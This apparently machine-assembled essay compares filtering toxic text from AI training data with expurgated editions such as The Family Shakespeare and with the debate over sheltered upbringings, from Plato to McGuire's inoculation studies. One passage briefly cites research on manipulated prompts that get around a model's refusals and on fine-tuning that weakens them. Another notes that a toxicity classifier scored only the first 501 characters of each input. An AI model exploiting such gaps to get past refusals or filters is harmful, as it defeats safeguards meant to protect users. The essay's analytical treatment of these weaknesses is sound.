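# Expurgated Books, Sheltered Childhoods and the Filtering of Toxic Text from AI Training Data

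## Toxic text, filtering and the comparison with human learners

Filtering is the removal of unwanted text from a language model's training data. A language model is a computer program that produces text. It learns language, and most of its general knowledge, from an enormous collection of writing, much of which its developers copy from the public web. That collection includes insults, threats, obscenity and hatred, which researchers call toxic text. Many developers delete what they can find of it before training begins.

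The Bowdlers cut indecent material from Shakespeare so that families could hear the plays read aloud, and parents have long kept certain books, films and companions away from their children. Critics of both have complained that such protection leaves people ignorant without making them good. Much the same disagreement has arisen over filtering toxic text from the training data of language models. Unlike editors and parents, researchers can train two otherwise identical models, one on a cleaner body of text than the other, and compare them.

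### Pretraining and post-training

Developers train a model in stages, and pretraining is the first and longest. The developer splits a huge corpus (a body of text) into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs the model over one passage after another. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is about 0.7 if *p* is 50% and about 4.6 if *p* is 1%. The procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the average penalty. This average is called the cross-entropy loss, and researchers often use it as a rough measure of how well a model handles language. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts the pretraining of the company's model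 at 23.8 trillion tokens.

The loss does not depend on whether the text is kind or decent. On a page of abuse, the best prediction of the next sentence is usually more abuse, and a model that predicts it well gets a lower loss.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, since many web pages are lists of questions. Post-training then turns the base model into a system that behaves more predictably. According to *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the usual methods are fine-tuning on curated examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which ratings from people or another AI system reward some answers over others. Most of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes from this stage. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025)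 uses the term "post-training" more broadly, to include adjustments to a running model, such as a standing instruction to be respectful, or steering, which shifts the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction) in a direction associated with a trait.

Li, Tang and colleagues call filtering the most common approach to safety at the pretraining stage; the main alternative is to rewrite harmful text into a safer form. The base model is trained without the text a filter deletes, and that text stays missing unless post-training puts some of it back.

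### From score to deletion

Nobody can read trillions of tokens, so developers use a toxicity classifier, a program that scores text. Researchers have relied most on Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is impolite or unreasonable and would probably drive somebody out of the conversation. The service scores each piece of text from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely), and also scores narrower attributes, including insult, threat, profanity and identity attack. Jigsaw trained it on comments from online forums that human annotators had labelled.

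The developer then chooses a threshold and deletes every document that scores above it, so a lower threshold makes the filter stricter. Jigsaw's documentation recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9 depending on the purpose, according to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023).

Suppose a retired bus driver writes a web page about her working life. She begins by quoting what a drunken passenger shouted at her on her last shift, and explains why one of the words hurt more than the others. The rest of the page is about routes, timetables and colleagues. A classifier gives the page a toxicity score of 0.42, and a filter removes every page that scores above a chosen threshold. When Longpre and colleagues filtered C4, a widely used corpus of English web text from 2019, they kept 95% of the data at a threshold of 0.9, 76% at 0.5 and 61% at 0.3. The bus driver's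 page would be kept at the first two thresholds and removed at the third. Because this kind of filter removes whole documents, her explanation and her timetables would be deleted along with the insult.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the score corresponds neither to severity nor to agreement among annotators, so 0.42 cannot safely be read as an amount of toxicity or as a forecast that 42 readers in 100 would object. Jigsaw normalised the score against a dataset that was half toxic, a proportion unlike that of any real corpus. The annotation rules were also looser than the published definition, which requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away. Annotators could apply the label for either reason alone.

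The classifier also has no information about who is speaking or to whom, so it scores a quoted insult much as it would score the insult itself. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit that the published documentation omits. If the bus driver had put the passenger's outburst in her last paragraph, and a developer had submitted the page in one piece, the outburst would not have affected the score.

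Longpre and colleagues write that they have no independent standard of toxicity. They call a document "toxic" if it triggers the classifier, whether or not a human reader would find it toxic. Most studies of filtering use the word in this sense.

Researchers have also used Perspective both to filter training data and to grade what the trained models write. Hartmann and colleagues object that this hides the tool's mistakes. A hateful remark in polite language can get past the filter into the training data, turn up in a model's output, and go undetected again when Perspective grades that output. The older measurements will soon be impossible to rerun, because the service stays active only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

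### Two opposed intuitions

The case for removing toxic text is first that a pretrained model reproduces the patterns of its corpus, so a corpus with less abuse should produce a model that writes less abuse. Imitation here is more than a metaphor from child-rearing, because the training loss is lower when the model reproduces those patterns.

One argument for keeping some toxic text is that a learner needs to have seen some toxic and some harmless writing to tell them apart. Li, Chen and colleagues worry more broadly that deleting toxic text makes the data less diverse and stops the model from building a complete representation of the world, which includes people who use such language.

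These intuitions support opposite policies, but both could be true. Filtering might make a model write less abuse and also make it worse at recognizing abuse, and Longpre and colleagues did find that their heavily filtered models were worse at recognizing toxicity. If both effects are real, the questions are how large each one is and which stage of training can best make up for the damage.

The case for filtering toxic text from pretraining data depends largely on how reliable post-training is. If post-training can reliably stop a model from writing abuse, there is little reason to filter earlier and make the model worse at recognizing abuse. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers prioritize recognition during pretraining and use later methods to prevent toxic output. The case for filtering is stronger if post-training is fragile, and there are signs that it is. Li, Tang and colleagues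 cite work in which manipulated prompts get around a model's refusals, and in which further fine-tuning, even on harmless tasks, weakens them. On that evidence, it seems better for a model never to have acquired the tendency to write abuse.

Both intuitions also have gaps. The argument from imitation depends on the assumption that a model can only repeat what was in its corpus, but Li, Tang and colleagues found, in a small artificial world of drugs and their effects, that models could work out harmful answers from harmless facts. The argument from recognition leaves open how much bad text a model needs, and when. A modest set of labelled examples after pretraining might work as well as millions of raw pages during it, but only an experiment can settle that.

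### Four things that "naive" can mean

People who object to filtering, like people who object to a sheltered upbringing, tend to say it produces naivety. The word covers at least four conditions, which experimenters measure in different ways.

A learner may be naive in that it fails to recognize toxic text. Longpre and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning each of their models on statements labelled offensive or inoffensive, then having it classify new ones. Even the most heavily filtered model had therefore seen labelled abuse before the test, so a poor result means that fine-tuning did not make up for what pretraining left out. Researchers can also examine a model with a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to its internal activations. If the probe accurately separates toxic from harmless text, the model represents the distinction somewhere, whether or not its output reflects it.

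"Naive" can also mean innocent, in the sense that the learner does not produce toxic text. Most people would consider this the purpose of filtering, not a defect. In the standard test of toxic generation, researchers give a model the opening of a passage, have it write many continuations, and count those that a classifier marks as toxic. In one of their tests, Longpre and colleagues drew 25 continuations for each opening and used a cut-off of 0.5. Avoiding toxic language is separate from recognizing it, in people as well as in models. A four-year-old may repeat a swear word from the playground without knowing what it means, while a professional censor can know every swear word and use none. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that toxic speech often comes from speakers who are unaware of the many ways a remark can be toxic. If so, a learner that recognizes toxicity poorly could sometimes produce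 more of it.

A model can also be naive in the sense that it lacks information somebody could use to do harm. Toxicity filters are a poor tool for removing such information, because they can miss calm, well-written instructions for making a poison while removing obscene abuse that may contain no useful information. Developers who want to remove knowledge need a filter that selects by subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, built one that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their filtered models were much weaker in medicine, but the researchers could still train them to behave properly when asked medical questions.

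That last finding touches on a less familiar sense of the word, which is how easily a learner can be corrected afterwards. A pupil who has never met a certain fault might be easy to keep from it, or she might not understand the warning against it. A developer can test this in models by applying the same correction to models with different pretraining, then measuring how much toxic output remains and how much general ability is lost. Li, Chen and colleagues ran this comparison and reported that models with some posts from the forum 4chan in their pretraining data wrote more toxic text before correction but less after it.

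The claim that filtering makes models naive can't be tested until someone specifies which of these conditions "naive" refers to, because they can occur in almost any combination. For example, a filtered model might be innocent and poor at recognition but still fully informed about explosives and easy to correct.

### What a human case would have to show

Model experiments allow closely controlled comparisons. Longpre and colleagues varied only the pretraining data and kept the architecture, later fine-tuning and tests the same, so they could trace systematic differences in the results to that data. But filtering makes a corpus smaller as well as cleaner, and less text can hurt a model whatever the text was about. Longpre and colleagues concede that this may explain why their filtered models did worse on general question-answering. Li, Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the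 amount of clean text constant and adding toxic text to it.

Human cases rarely come close to this. Families who buy an expurgated book or keep a child away from television may differ from other families in religion, income, schooling and much else, and any of these differences could account for how the child turns out. The child may also find the full text at a friend's house. To count as evidence about exposure, a human case would need groups that are otherwise alike and a reliable record of what each group was exposed to. It would also need separate measures of the four kinds of naivety. A finding that sheltered children swear less, for example, would not show whether they can recognize cruelty.

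A finding about children is evidence about models only if there is reason to think the effect depends on a process that both learners share. Such a reason is hard to find. Children do not learn to speak by predicting trillions of tokens. A child who hears an insult also sees the face of the person it was meant for, might be scolded for repeating it, and can ask what it meant. A page in a corpus has none of this context unless the text includes some, as the bus driver's page does. So if exposure turned out to benefit children, the benefit might come from an adult's explanation, and the finding would not support adding raw abuse to a corpus.

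The observation about children could still suggest a hypothesis to test. Researchers might train one model on abusive text with an explanation attached and another on the same text without it, then compare how well the models recognize abuse, how much of it they generate and how easily they can be corrected. That comparison would be the first actual test of the hypothesis.

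## The Family Shakespeare and other expurgated editions

An expurgated edition is a book whose editor has cut or altered passages they considered indecent or harmful. The best-known example in English is *The Family Shakespeare*, edited by Henrietta Maria Bowdler and her brother Thomas, whose surname is the source of the verb "bowdlerize". Long before they published it, their father read the plays aloud to the family, and only later did they realise that he had been leaving out or changing whatever he thought unfit for his wife and children. According to the preface of 1807, his listeners had enjoyed *Lear*, *Hamlet* and *Othello* with no reason to suspect an omission. The Bowdlers published their edition because most families had no father who could make such changes while reading.

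### Two editors and a rule

Henrietta did most of the work on the first edition, which came out in 1807 in four small volumes and contained 20 plays. She removed about a tenth of the text, aiming to take out "every thing that could give just offence to the religious and virtuous mind", as quoted on Senate House Library's page on *The Family Shakespeare*. Most of what she cut was sexual or referred to Roman Catholicism. She also admitted that she sometimes shortened scenes she found uninteresting or absurd, and sometimes replaced obsolete words with current ones. She supplied no notes. She wanted young readers of both sexes to meet Shakespeare's beauties "unmixed with any thing that can raise a blush on the cheek of modesty", a phrase the Golda Meir Library quotes from the preface.

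The 1807 edition did not name an editor. Thomas, a trained physician who had given up medicine and turned to prison reform and chess, took over the project and published 36 plays in ten volumes under his own name in 1818. EBSCO, a library reference service, suggests that he wanted to protect his sister from people who would judge her for working so closely with the offensive passages. To remove an obscene joke she had to understand it, and a respectable woman could not easily admit to that. The Golda Meir Library's description of the 1807 set still credits Thomas with the cuts.

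Thomas restored several scenes that his sister had dropped, and censored sexual and religious allusions more heavily than she had. His title page, as recorded by the Women's Print History Project, promised to add nothing to the original and to omit only what "cannot with propriety be read aloud in a family". By this rule, a line fails if a father would be embarrassed to read it to his children, whatever its effect on somebody reading alone. In a preface that the Claremont Colleges Library quotes from its 1843 copy, Thomas describes a father reading to his family on a winter's evening in the country, and says he wants to save the father from having to stop and look ahead. The Bowdlers set their standard for this one use, much as Jigsaw recommends different thresholds for different purposes.

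### What the edits did to the scenes

The most frequently quoted edit, which changes Lady Macbeth's "Out, damned spot!" to "Out, crimson spot!", comes from an 1865 edition by Thomas and Stephen Bulfinch. Newspaper writers and writers on style have wrongly attributed it to Bowdler. The edits below are the Bowdlers' own.

| Scene | Shakespeare | *The Family Shakespeare* |
|---|---|---|
| *Othello*, act 1: Iago wakes Desdemona's father | "your daughter and the Moor are now making the beast with two backs" | "your daughter and the Moor are now together" |
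| *Hamlet*, act 3: the court sits down to watch a play | Hamlet asks to lie in Ophelia's lap and makes obscene jokes at her expense | Hamlet lies down at her feet and says nothing to her |
| *Titus Andronicus*, act 2: Aaron urges two brothers to rape Lavinia | "revel in Lavinia's treasury" | "revel with Lavinia" |
| *Henry IV, Part 2*: the tavern | Doll Tearsheet, a prostitute, keeps company with Falstaff | Doll does not appear |

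In the *Othello* scene, Iago tries to enrage an old man by making him picture his daughter as an animal. Bowdler also cut the lines just before, about an old black ram and a white ewe, leaving only a report that two people are in the same place. A reader can still follow the plot but could miss how Iago manipulates people, and that he exploits the old man's contempt for Othello's race.

A careful reader might notice the cut in *Hamlet*, because Ophelia still remarks that Hamlet is merry when he has only sat down. In the full text, she is politely answering a man who has just humiliated her in public, so the cut removes some evidence of how he treats her.

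Bowdler's changes do the most damage to Aaron's speech in *Titus*, which incites the rape of Lavinia. "Revel with Lavinia" could be read as an invitation to a party. Bowdler left other references to the rape in the play, so a reader would probably work out what had happened, but would learn very little from this scene about how to recognize a threat.

Removing Doll Tearsheet mostly weakens the play's characterization, because Falstaff loses the person to whom he admits he is old in Shakespeare's tavern scene.

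Another cut in *Hamlet* was a mistake by the Bowdlers' own standards. The Ghost, speaking of his widow's marriage to his murderer, contrasts virtue, which lewdness cannot move, with lust, which will leave a "celestial bed" to "prey on garbage". This is about as firm a condemnation of lust as the play contains, but Bowdler removed it, presumably because it mentions lewdness, lust and a bed. Toxicity classifiers make a similar mistake when they flag a text for the insults it quotes.

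Many of the other edits did hardly any damage. Hamlet's "For God's love" becomes "For Heaven's love", and Mercutio's obscene joke about the time of day in *Romeo and Juliet* becomes a plain statement that it is noon. The number of edits is therefore a poor guide to what readers lost.

### The plays he could not clean

Thomas Bowdler knew that his method had limits. In his preface to *Othello*, which Cambridge University Press reissued online in 2010, he calls the play one of the noblest works of dramatic genius and its subject "unfortunately little suited to family reading". The supposed proofs of Desdemona's adultery are inherently indelicate, but they have to stay because they make Iago's lies believable. If an editor cuts them, Othello murders his wife on almost no evidence and becomes a guiltier man than the one Shakespeare wrote.

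Bowdler tried to remove the indecent expressions from the minor characters' speeches, but he kept much of Othello's own abuse because removing it would mean "losing sight of the horror of those passions". A reader has to hear some of what jealousy sounds like to be appalled by it. The argument for leaving some toxic text in a training corpus is similar. Bowdler advised anyone still uneasy to move the play "from the parlour to the cabinet", a small private room, where he thought a reader would get moral instruction as well as pleasure.

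*Measure for Measure*, in which a judge demands sex from a novice nun in exchange for sparing her brother's life, gave Bowdler even more trouble. He complained that the indecent expressions were "so interwoven with the story" that he could hardly separate the two, and that the wicked characters went unpunished. In 1818 he gave up and reprinted a version that the actor John Philip Kemble had prepared for the stage about fifteen years earlier, but in 1820 he published his own.

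Kitzes (2013), in *The Hazards of Expurgation*, reads Bowdler's work on *Measure for Measure* as an attempt to reconcile nostalgia for the talk of literary circles like Samuel Johnson's with an acceptance of the plays as carefully edited printed texts. A father reading aloud can judge his audience each evening and leave out less as the children grow up, whereas a printed edition has the same cuts for every family that buys it, and a family that disagrees with them cannot adjust them.

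### Latin for the Dauphin, and Byron's appendix

Teachers of Latin had faced the problem long before the Bowdlers, because many of the authors they most admired were among the most indecent. In the 1670s scholars working for the French court began a series of Latin classics for the education of Louis XIV's eldest son, the Dauphin. The volumes carried the words *ad usum Delphini*, "for the use of the Dauphin", and had a simpler Latin paraphrase beside the text, with notes and an index. Printers elsewhere reissued them, so generations of other schoolboys used them, and the phrase came to describe texts cleaned up for the young.

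Martial, a Roman poet of the first century, was hard to expurgate because he wrote hundreds of short epigrams, many of them obscene, and cutting those would have left an edition visibly incomplete. A Delphin edition published in Amsterdam in 1701 collects the obscene epigrams in an appendix of about 55 pages. A Latin remark explains that this is so that certain hard-to-please people would find nothing missing.

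Byron, in Canto I of *Don Juan* (1819), gave that appendix to his hero. Juan's mother, Donna Inez, inspects all his studies in advance. He learns dead languages and the more abstruse sciences but no natural history, and never sees a page that "hints continuation of the species". The classics are awkward, and his tutors have to apologise for the loves of the gods. Byron's narrator then goes through the unsuitable authors one at a time, from Ovid and Anacreon to Martial, so that any schoolboy who reads the stanzas comes away with a reading list. Juan gets the best edition, from which learned men have removed "the grosser parts". But because they pity the mutilated poet, they put everything they removed at the back,

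"Which saves, in fact, the trouble of an index."

Byron adds that the passages stand there in a troop instead of being scattered through the book. In a note, he insists that such an edition of Martial really existed.

The joke works because any filter needs someone to find the bad passages before they can be removed, and that person must know more about indecency than the reader whom the edition protects. Juan's learned editors had read every line, and so had Henrietta Bowdler, since nobody could edit a play like *Othello* without looking at its indecent passages. Yet an acquaintance of her youth, later the Earl of Minto, recorded her saying that she kept her eyes shut while the dancers were on stage at the opera, because the sight was too indelicate to bear.

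The other fact is that the finished selection is informative. A boy with the ordinary Martial would have to read all of it, in Latin, to discover which epigrams his teachers thought obscene. The Delphin edition gathers them together, so he can learn the category from a few dozen examples. Developers who filter a corpus end up with a similar collection. Jigsaw's classifier began with a set of labelled comments, and the text a filter removes forms a new one. Developers can later show a model some of that text with the labels attached, which may be a good way to teach it to recognise toxic text.

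An editor can move Martial's epigrams to an appendix with little loss, because each is a complete poem. Iago's speech about the ram and the ewe would lose much more, because its viciousness depends on whom he says it to and the effect he wants.

### Cutting, altering and withholding

"Expurgation" covers three operations, and each does a different kind of damage.

Cutting removes a passage and keeps the rest. The Bowdlers claimed to do this, and mostly did. Whatever depended on the missing passage, like Ophelia's remark, no longer makes sense. A language model trained on Bowdler's *Hamlet* would learn a small false lesson, that a woman calls a man merry when he lies down without a word. One scene would make no measurable difference, but a filter that cut every insult and left every reply would teach the same kind of false lesson across a whole corpus.

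Altering replaces the removed words with others. Bowdler did this too, despite his title page, since "together" is not in Shakespeare's line. Other editors went much further. The First Amendment Encyclopedia mentions some who rewrote *King Lear* with a happy ending, the first of whom was Nahum Tate, in 1681. Charles and Mary Lamb's *Tales from Shakespeare*, published in the same year as Henrietta's edition, retold 20 plays as stories for children and seldom quoted the originals. An altered text is dangerous because it reads smoothly, so the reader has no sign that anything has changed and may take the editor's words for the author's. But an alteration can also keep information that a cut would lose. A reader of the first act of Bowdler's *Othello* still learns that Desdemona and Othello are together.

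Withholding removes the whole work. William Sankey, a seventeenth-century Jesuit, crossed out what he disapproved of in a copy of the Second Folio (the 1632 collection of Shakespeare's plays) that belonged to the English College in Valladolid. *Too Much Succulence*, in the *London Review of Books*, describes the copy, now in Washington, as having redactions all over its pages and no *Measure for Measure*. The article raises the question of how much of the play Sankey had crossed out before he tore it from the book. A reader of that copy would lose the play's good lines along with the bad ones, but could see from any list of the plays that it was missing.

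Machine filters also withhold, cut or alter text. Longpre and colleagues' threshold filter withholds whole pages, and the word lists that developers have applied to web text usually do the same. Rathi and Radford cut single tokens, and a model that rewrites harmful text alters it. Cutting would keep the bus driver's timetables, but her explanation of why the passenger's word hurt would refer to a word that no longer appears.

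### Defenders and critics

The 1807 edition attracted three reviews. One reviewer approved, another thought the cuts needless, and the third suggested that the only satisfactory edition would be a folio of blank pages. Thomas's version sold modestly until 1821–22, when the two leading literary journals quarrelled over it. *Blackwood's Magazine* called it "prudery in pasteboard". In the *Edinburgh Review*, Francis Jeffrey defended it, arguing that Shakespeare contained many passages that a father could not read to his children or a brother to his sister. In the extract that First Things' *Bowdlerized Shakespeare* reprints, he dwells on the distress of reaching such a line too late to avoid it, when no paraphrase will hide the embarrassment. His argument holds even if the passages corrupt no one, because the edition spares the person reading aloud, and a family might reasonably buy it for that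 reason alone.

The quarrel helped sales. Senate House Library reports fifty editions of *The Family Shakespeare* by 1900. By another count, there were seven rival expurgated Shakespeares in 1850 and almost fifty by 1900. The two figures of fifty may well be the same number, applied to Bowdler's book in one case and to all its competitors in the other.

The best defence came in 1894 from Algernon Charles Swinburne, a poet whose own early verse had scandalised reviewers. Bowdler, he wrote, had served Shakespeare better than anyone else, because his edition let people give the plays to "intelligent and imaginative children". Smithsonian Magazine likewise describes the Bowdlers as wanting to bring Shakespeare to the masses. This defence depends on what the child would have read otherwise. An edition with a tenth of the text missing was a large gain for a girl whose parents would have kept the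 plays from her, but a loss for one whose parents would have given her the full text. Both sorts of household certainly existed, and the sales figures do not distinguish between them.

In 1916 Richard Whiteing attacked *The Family Shakespeare* in an article titled "Bowdler Bowdlerised". He found the cuts inconsistent and compared their editor to "a baby playing with a pair of shears". He argued that children should learn from Shakespeare how to meet the facts of life, not be shielded from them. *The Nation* thought he exaggerated wildly but conceded that the public agreed with him, and by 1925 the book was all but obsolete. Noel Perrin's *Dr. Bowdler's Legacy* (1969), the standard history of expurgated books in England and America, attributes the change to Freudian psychology, feminism and the mass media.

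The charge of inconsistency is hard to answer. Any rule that one person applies by hand to 36 plays will have odd results, and the Ghost's speech is one of them. The charge of falsification needs more care. Molly Yarn, in *Shakespeare's "Lady Editors"*, points out that the Bowdlers and the Lambs both acknowledged in their introductions that the text was incomplete, and assumed that a qualified mediator, such as a father, would stand between the child and the full Shakespeare. Buyers of the 1818 edition could read on the title page that words were missing, but without notes they could not tell where. The title page also misled them about the scenes where Bowdler had put in words of his own.

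### What the readers failed to learn

Nobody seems to have measured how *The Family Shakespeare* affected the children who read it. The evidence about the book consists of prefaces, reviews, editions and sales, which show what editors intended and what the public would buy. Perrin's account is a history of expurgation and of the taste that supported it. Neither Swinburne nor Whiteing knew whether a child who grew up on Bowdler was slower to recognize an Iago in later life, swore less, or was any more virtuous, though both wrote as if they knew.

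A fair comparison between children who read *The Family Shakespeare* and those who did not would have been hard to make, because it would have been difficult to record what else the children read. The full plays were on sale throughout the nineteenth century, and theatres performed them with cuts of their own. Readers could also find every deletion by comparing the expurgated edition with a complete one, much as Juan could find the passages cut from his schoolbooks in the appendix Byron describes in *Don Juan*.

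The Bowdlers are the only family whose reading history survives in any detail. As children, Henrietta and Thomas heard only filtered versions of Shakespeare's plays. This did not prevent them from recognizing indecency as adults, when they removed it from 36 of the plays. But they learned to recognize it by going back and reading the plays in full.

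## What is known about sheltered children

Henrietta and Thomas Bowdler grew up on edited Shakespeare and read the omitted passages as adults. Philosophers and writers have long disagreed about whether children should be sheltered in this way. Plato wanted censors to choose the stories that children hear. Milton had little respect for virtue that had never been tested by temptation. Locke wanted a tutor to reveal the world's vices a few at a time, and Rousseau wanted to keep them out of sight until the child could reason. All four argued from general views of the mind and from anecdote. Psychologists have since tested some of their claims, often on students and other adults.

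### Plato's censors

In Plato's *Republic*, which Paul Shorey translated in the 1930s, Socrates and his friends design an ideal city. In books 2 and 3 they plan the education of its guardians, the class that will defend and govern it, starting with the stories that mothers and nurses tell. Socrates proposes that censors approve the good stories and reject the others. They would reject most of the stories then in use, including much of Homer and Hesiod.

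Socrates argues that a young creature is most easily shaped at the beginning of its life, and that the opinions a child absorbs then tend to last for life. He also argues that children cannot tell an allegory from a literal statement, so a deeper meaning does not justify telling them a violent myth. He assumes that they copy what they hear about. In Hesiod, the god Cronos takes revenge on his father, and a young man who knew the tale could punish his own father without limit and say that he was following the greatest of the gods. Socrates would keep such stories from the young even if they were true. If such a story had to be told, he would allow only a tiny audience, sworn to secrecy, after the sacrifice of a huge animal that is almost impossible to get.

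Socrates would keep some stories if poets changed the lesson. They may write about the sufferings of Niobe, whose children the gods killed, if they explain that the gods acted justly and that the punishment did the sufferers good. Developers do something similar when they rewrite harmful text for a training corpus instead of deleting it.

He thinks the damage is cumulative. In the older translation on Project Gutenberg, he says that guardians must not grow up among "images of moral deformity", because they would graze on them daily in a poisonous pasture and store up corruption without noticing. He thinks good surroundings also work gradually. A child who lives among graceful things learns to dislike ugly ones before he can say why, and when he is old enough to reason, he welcomes reason because it is already familiar.

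Plato has Socrates admit an awkward consequence of this theory. Good people often seem simple when they are young and are easily deceived by the dishonest, because they have no examples of evil in their own souls. Socrates answers that a doctor gains from having had many diseases, since he treats bodies with his mind, and an illness of the body need not harm the mind. But a judge treats minds with his own mind, which a youth spent in crime would ruin. He should therefore be old, and should have learned about wickedness late, by watching it in other people for a long time.

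Plato also argues that a criminal makes a bad judge. In his account, a criminal looks clever among other crooks because he is on his guard, but foolish among honest people because he suspects everybody and cannot recognize an honest man. Plato concludes that a virtuous person can come to know vice, but a vicious person never knows virtue. His only support for this in the dialogue is that Socrates' companions agree, as they do with nearly everything Socrates says.

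Plato's guardians do meet temptation. From boyhood to maturity, the city tests them with frightening situations and then with pleasures, the way trainers lead colts into noise to see whether they are timid. Anyone who fails cannot rule. Plato uses these trials to pick out people of strong character and does not suggest that the trials strengthen anyone's character.

### Milton's adversary

John Milton's *Areopagitica* (1644) is a pamphlet in the form of a speech to the English Parliament, which had banned printing books without an official licenser's approval. Milton was writing about what adults could read, but his argument depends on a general theory of virtue, and people still quote it against sheltered upbringings.

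"I cannot praise a fugitive and cloistered virtue," Milton writes in *Areopagitica*, and he gives three reasons. People are born impure and are purified only by trial, which requires something to struggle against. Good and evil are so mixed together that people know good only by knowing evil, as Adam did after he ate the apple. And virtue consists in choosing, so a man who does right because nobody ever offered him anything else is like a puppet, "a mere artificial Adam". If Milton is right, a censor who removes temptation also removes virtue, since both are made of the same material.

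Milton recommends books as a relatively safe way to learn about vice. He says a sensible reader can use a bad book "to discover, to confute, to forewarn, and to illustrate". His example is Guyon, the knight of temperance in Edmund Spenser's *The Faerie Queene*. According to Milton, Spenser sends Guyon and his guide, a palmer, through the cave of Mammon and a bower of earthly bliss so that Guyon can see and know and still abstain. Milton misremembered the cave, which Guyon goes through without the palmer. He refuses everything Mammon offers and faints as soon as he is back in the open air.

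Milton also argues that licensing cannot work. People learn bad manners without books, so officials would also have to approve every lute, dance, balcony, dinner and suit of clothes. He compares the licenser to a man who tried to pen in the crows by shutting his park gate. Even complete success would not be enough, he says, because the strictest hermitage could not make young people chaste if they were not chaste when they arrived.

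In *Areopagitica*, Milton is more cautious about children than his admirers tend to remember. He concedes that "children and childish men" lack the skill to handle bad books, and that others may well urge them to leave such books alone. He denies only that any licenser could force them to. His case for reading everything therefore applies to readers who can already judge. He cites Dionysius of Alexandria, a third-century churchman who doubted whether he should read heretical books until a vision told him to read whatever he liked, because he was able to judge it. Milton leaves the task of producing such readers to "virtuous education", which he does not describe in the pamphlet.

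### Locke's tutor

John Locke described a sheltered upbringing in *Some Thoughts Concerning Education* (1693), which grew out of letters to his friend Edward Clarke about raising Clarke's son. Locke agrees with Plato about early impressions. He compares children's minds to a river near its source, where a light touch of the hand can send the water in a different direction, and he thinks that nine people in ten owe what they are to their education.

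Locke considers the loss of virtue the greater danger, because virtue is harder to acquire than knowledge of the world and a young man who loses it seldom gets it back, whereas shyness and ignorance wear off in company. He therefore thinks a father should protect innocence first, and he prefers a tutor at home to a school full of rough boys. Read alone, this part of his argument would seem to support the Bowdlers.

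Locke says that nothing is more common than young men who run wild as soon as they are released from a strict education. A boy raised in ignorance of the world finds it quite different from what his teachers told him, and Locke thinks a father could prevent this discovery only by shutting his son in a closet for life. What Locke calls "other kind of tutors" then easily persuade the boy that all his lessons were mere formalities for children, and that a man proves himself by breaking the rules. On this account, a boy who learns that his teachers hid part of the truth stops believing the rest of what they taught him.

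Locke therefore wants the tutor to tell the boy gradually which vices are in fashion and what tricks people will use to corrupt him, and to show him examples of young men ruined that way. The tutor should introduce him to the world as fast as he can bear it. Locke thinks an occasional misadventure may even help, provided it does not harm the boy's innocence, health or reputation. He also wants the boy to judge people accurately, with neither too much suspicion nor too much confidence, and the tutor to correct him if he leans either way.

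Locke believed in gradual hardening in general. He also advised parents to wash a child's feet every day in water that starts lukewarm and gets colder each time, and to buy him shoes that leak.

Locke raises the objection that showing a young man the vices of the age teaches him those vices. "That, I confess, is a good deal so, according as it is done," he replies. The method depends on the tutor's judgement, and Locke admits that such tutors are rare and expensive. He offers little evidence that it works. In his dedication he reports that the method had remarkable effects on one gentleman's son, but concedes that the child's good temper may have had a lot to do with it.

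### Rousseau's wall

Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Emile, or Education* (1762) starts from the opposite of Milton's premise about human nature. Rousseau believes children are naturally good and society spoils them, so he tells mothers to "raise a wall round your child's soul". He argues that a small child who smashes things or strangles a bird has no idea what he is doing. In his view, reason teaches people to know good and evil, and conscience cannot develop without it, so a child's actions before the age of reason are neither moral nor immoral.

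In *Emile*, Rousseau argues that early education should be negative, meaning that the tutor keeps vice and error away and does not yet try to teach virtue or truth. Ideally, the boy would reach the age of twelve strong, healthy and almost entirely ignorant, with no bad habits to hinder his reason as it developed. Rousseau objects even to La Fontaine's fables, which French children learned by heart, because children draw the wrong moral from them. When they hear how a fox flatters a crow until it drops its cheese, they laugh at the crow and side with the fox. This is a plausible example of Plato's claim that children misread allegories. Emile learns about human wickedness as an adolescent, partly through history, which lets him observe it without taking part.

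Rousseau does not shelter Emile from physical pain. He would be vexed if the boy never hurt himself, and he wants him to run about a meadow every day and fall over, "the oftener the better". A small child's falls do little damage and teach him to get up again. Rousseau thinks that adults who rush to comfort him teach him to be afraid.

Rousseau also asks parents who claim to be curing a child's evil tendencies how they know that their precautions did not cause those tendencies. It is a good question, but it applies equally to his own scheme, since he says early on that his pupil is imaginary.

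All four writers expect a good adult to know something about vice, and none recommends unrestricted exposure for small children. They disagree about when a person should learn about vice and what has to come first. Plato and Rousseau think a long acquaintance with good things prepares a person to recognize bad ones. Milton thinks people learn what good is only by comparing it with evil, and Locke thinks a guide can teach both if he doesn't wait too long. Some of these disagreements depend on facts that psychologists can study, such as whether untested convictions survive an attack.

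### Beliefs that nobody had attacked

In the early 1960s the American psychologist William McGuire studied how well people defend beliefs they have never had to defend. He used what he called cultural truisms, statements that almost everyone around him accepted and hardly anyone had heard questioned. Examples were that people should brush their teeth after every meal and that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to detect tuberculosis early.

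McGuire and Papageorgis (1961), in *The Relative Efficacy of Various Types of Prior Belief-Defense in Producing Immunity Against Persuasion*, studied about 130 students at the University of Illinois. For some truisms, the students worked through arguments in favour, which the researchers called a supportive defence. For others, they saw a few arguments against the truism, each with a refutation. In a later session, they read essays attacking the truisms, then rated their agreement with the truisms on a scale up to 15.

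| What the students met | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| No defence and no attack | 12.6 |
| Attack only | 6.6 |
| Supportive defence, then attack | 7.4 |
| Refuted counterarguments, then attack | 10.3 |

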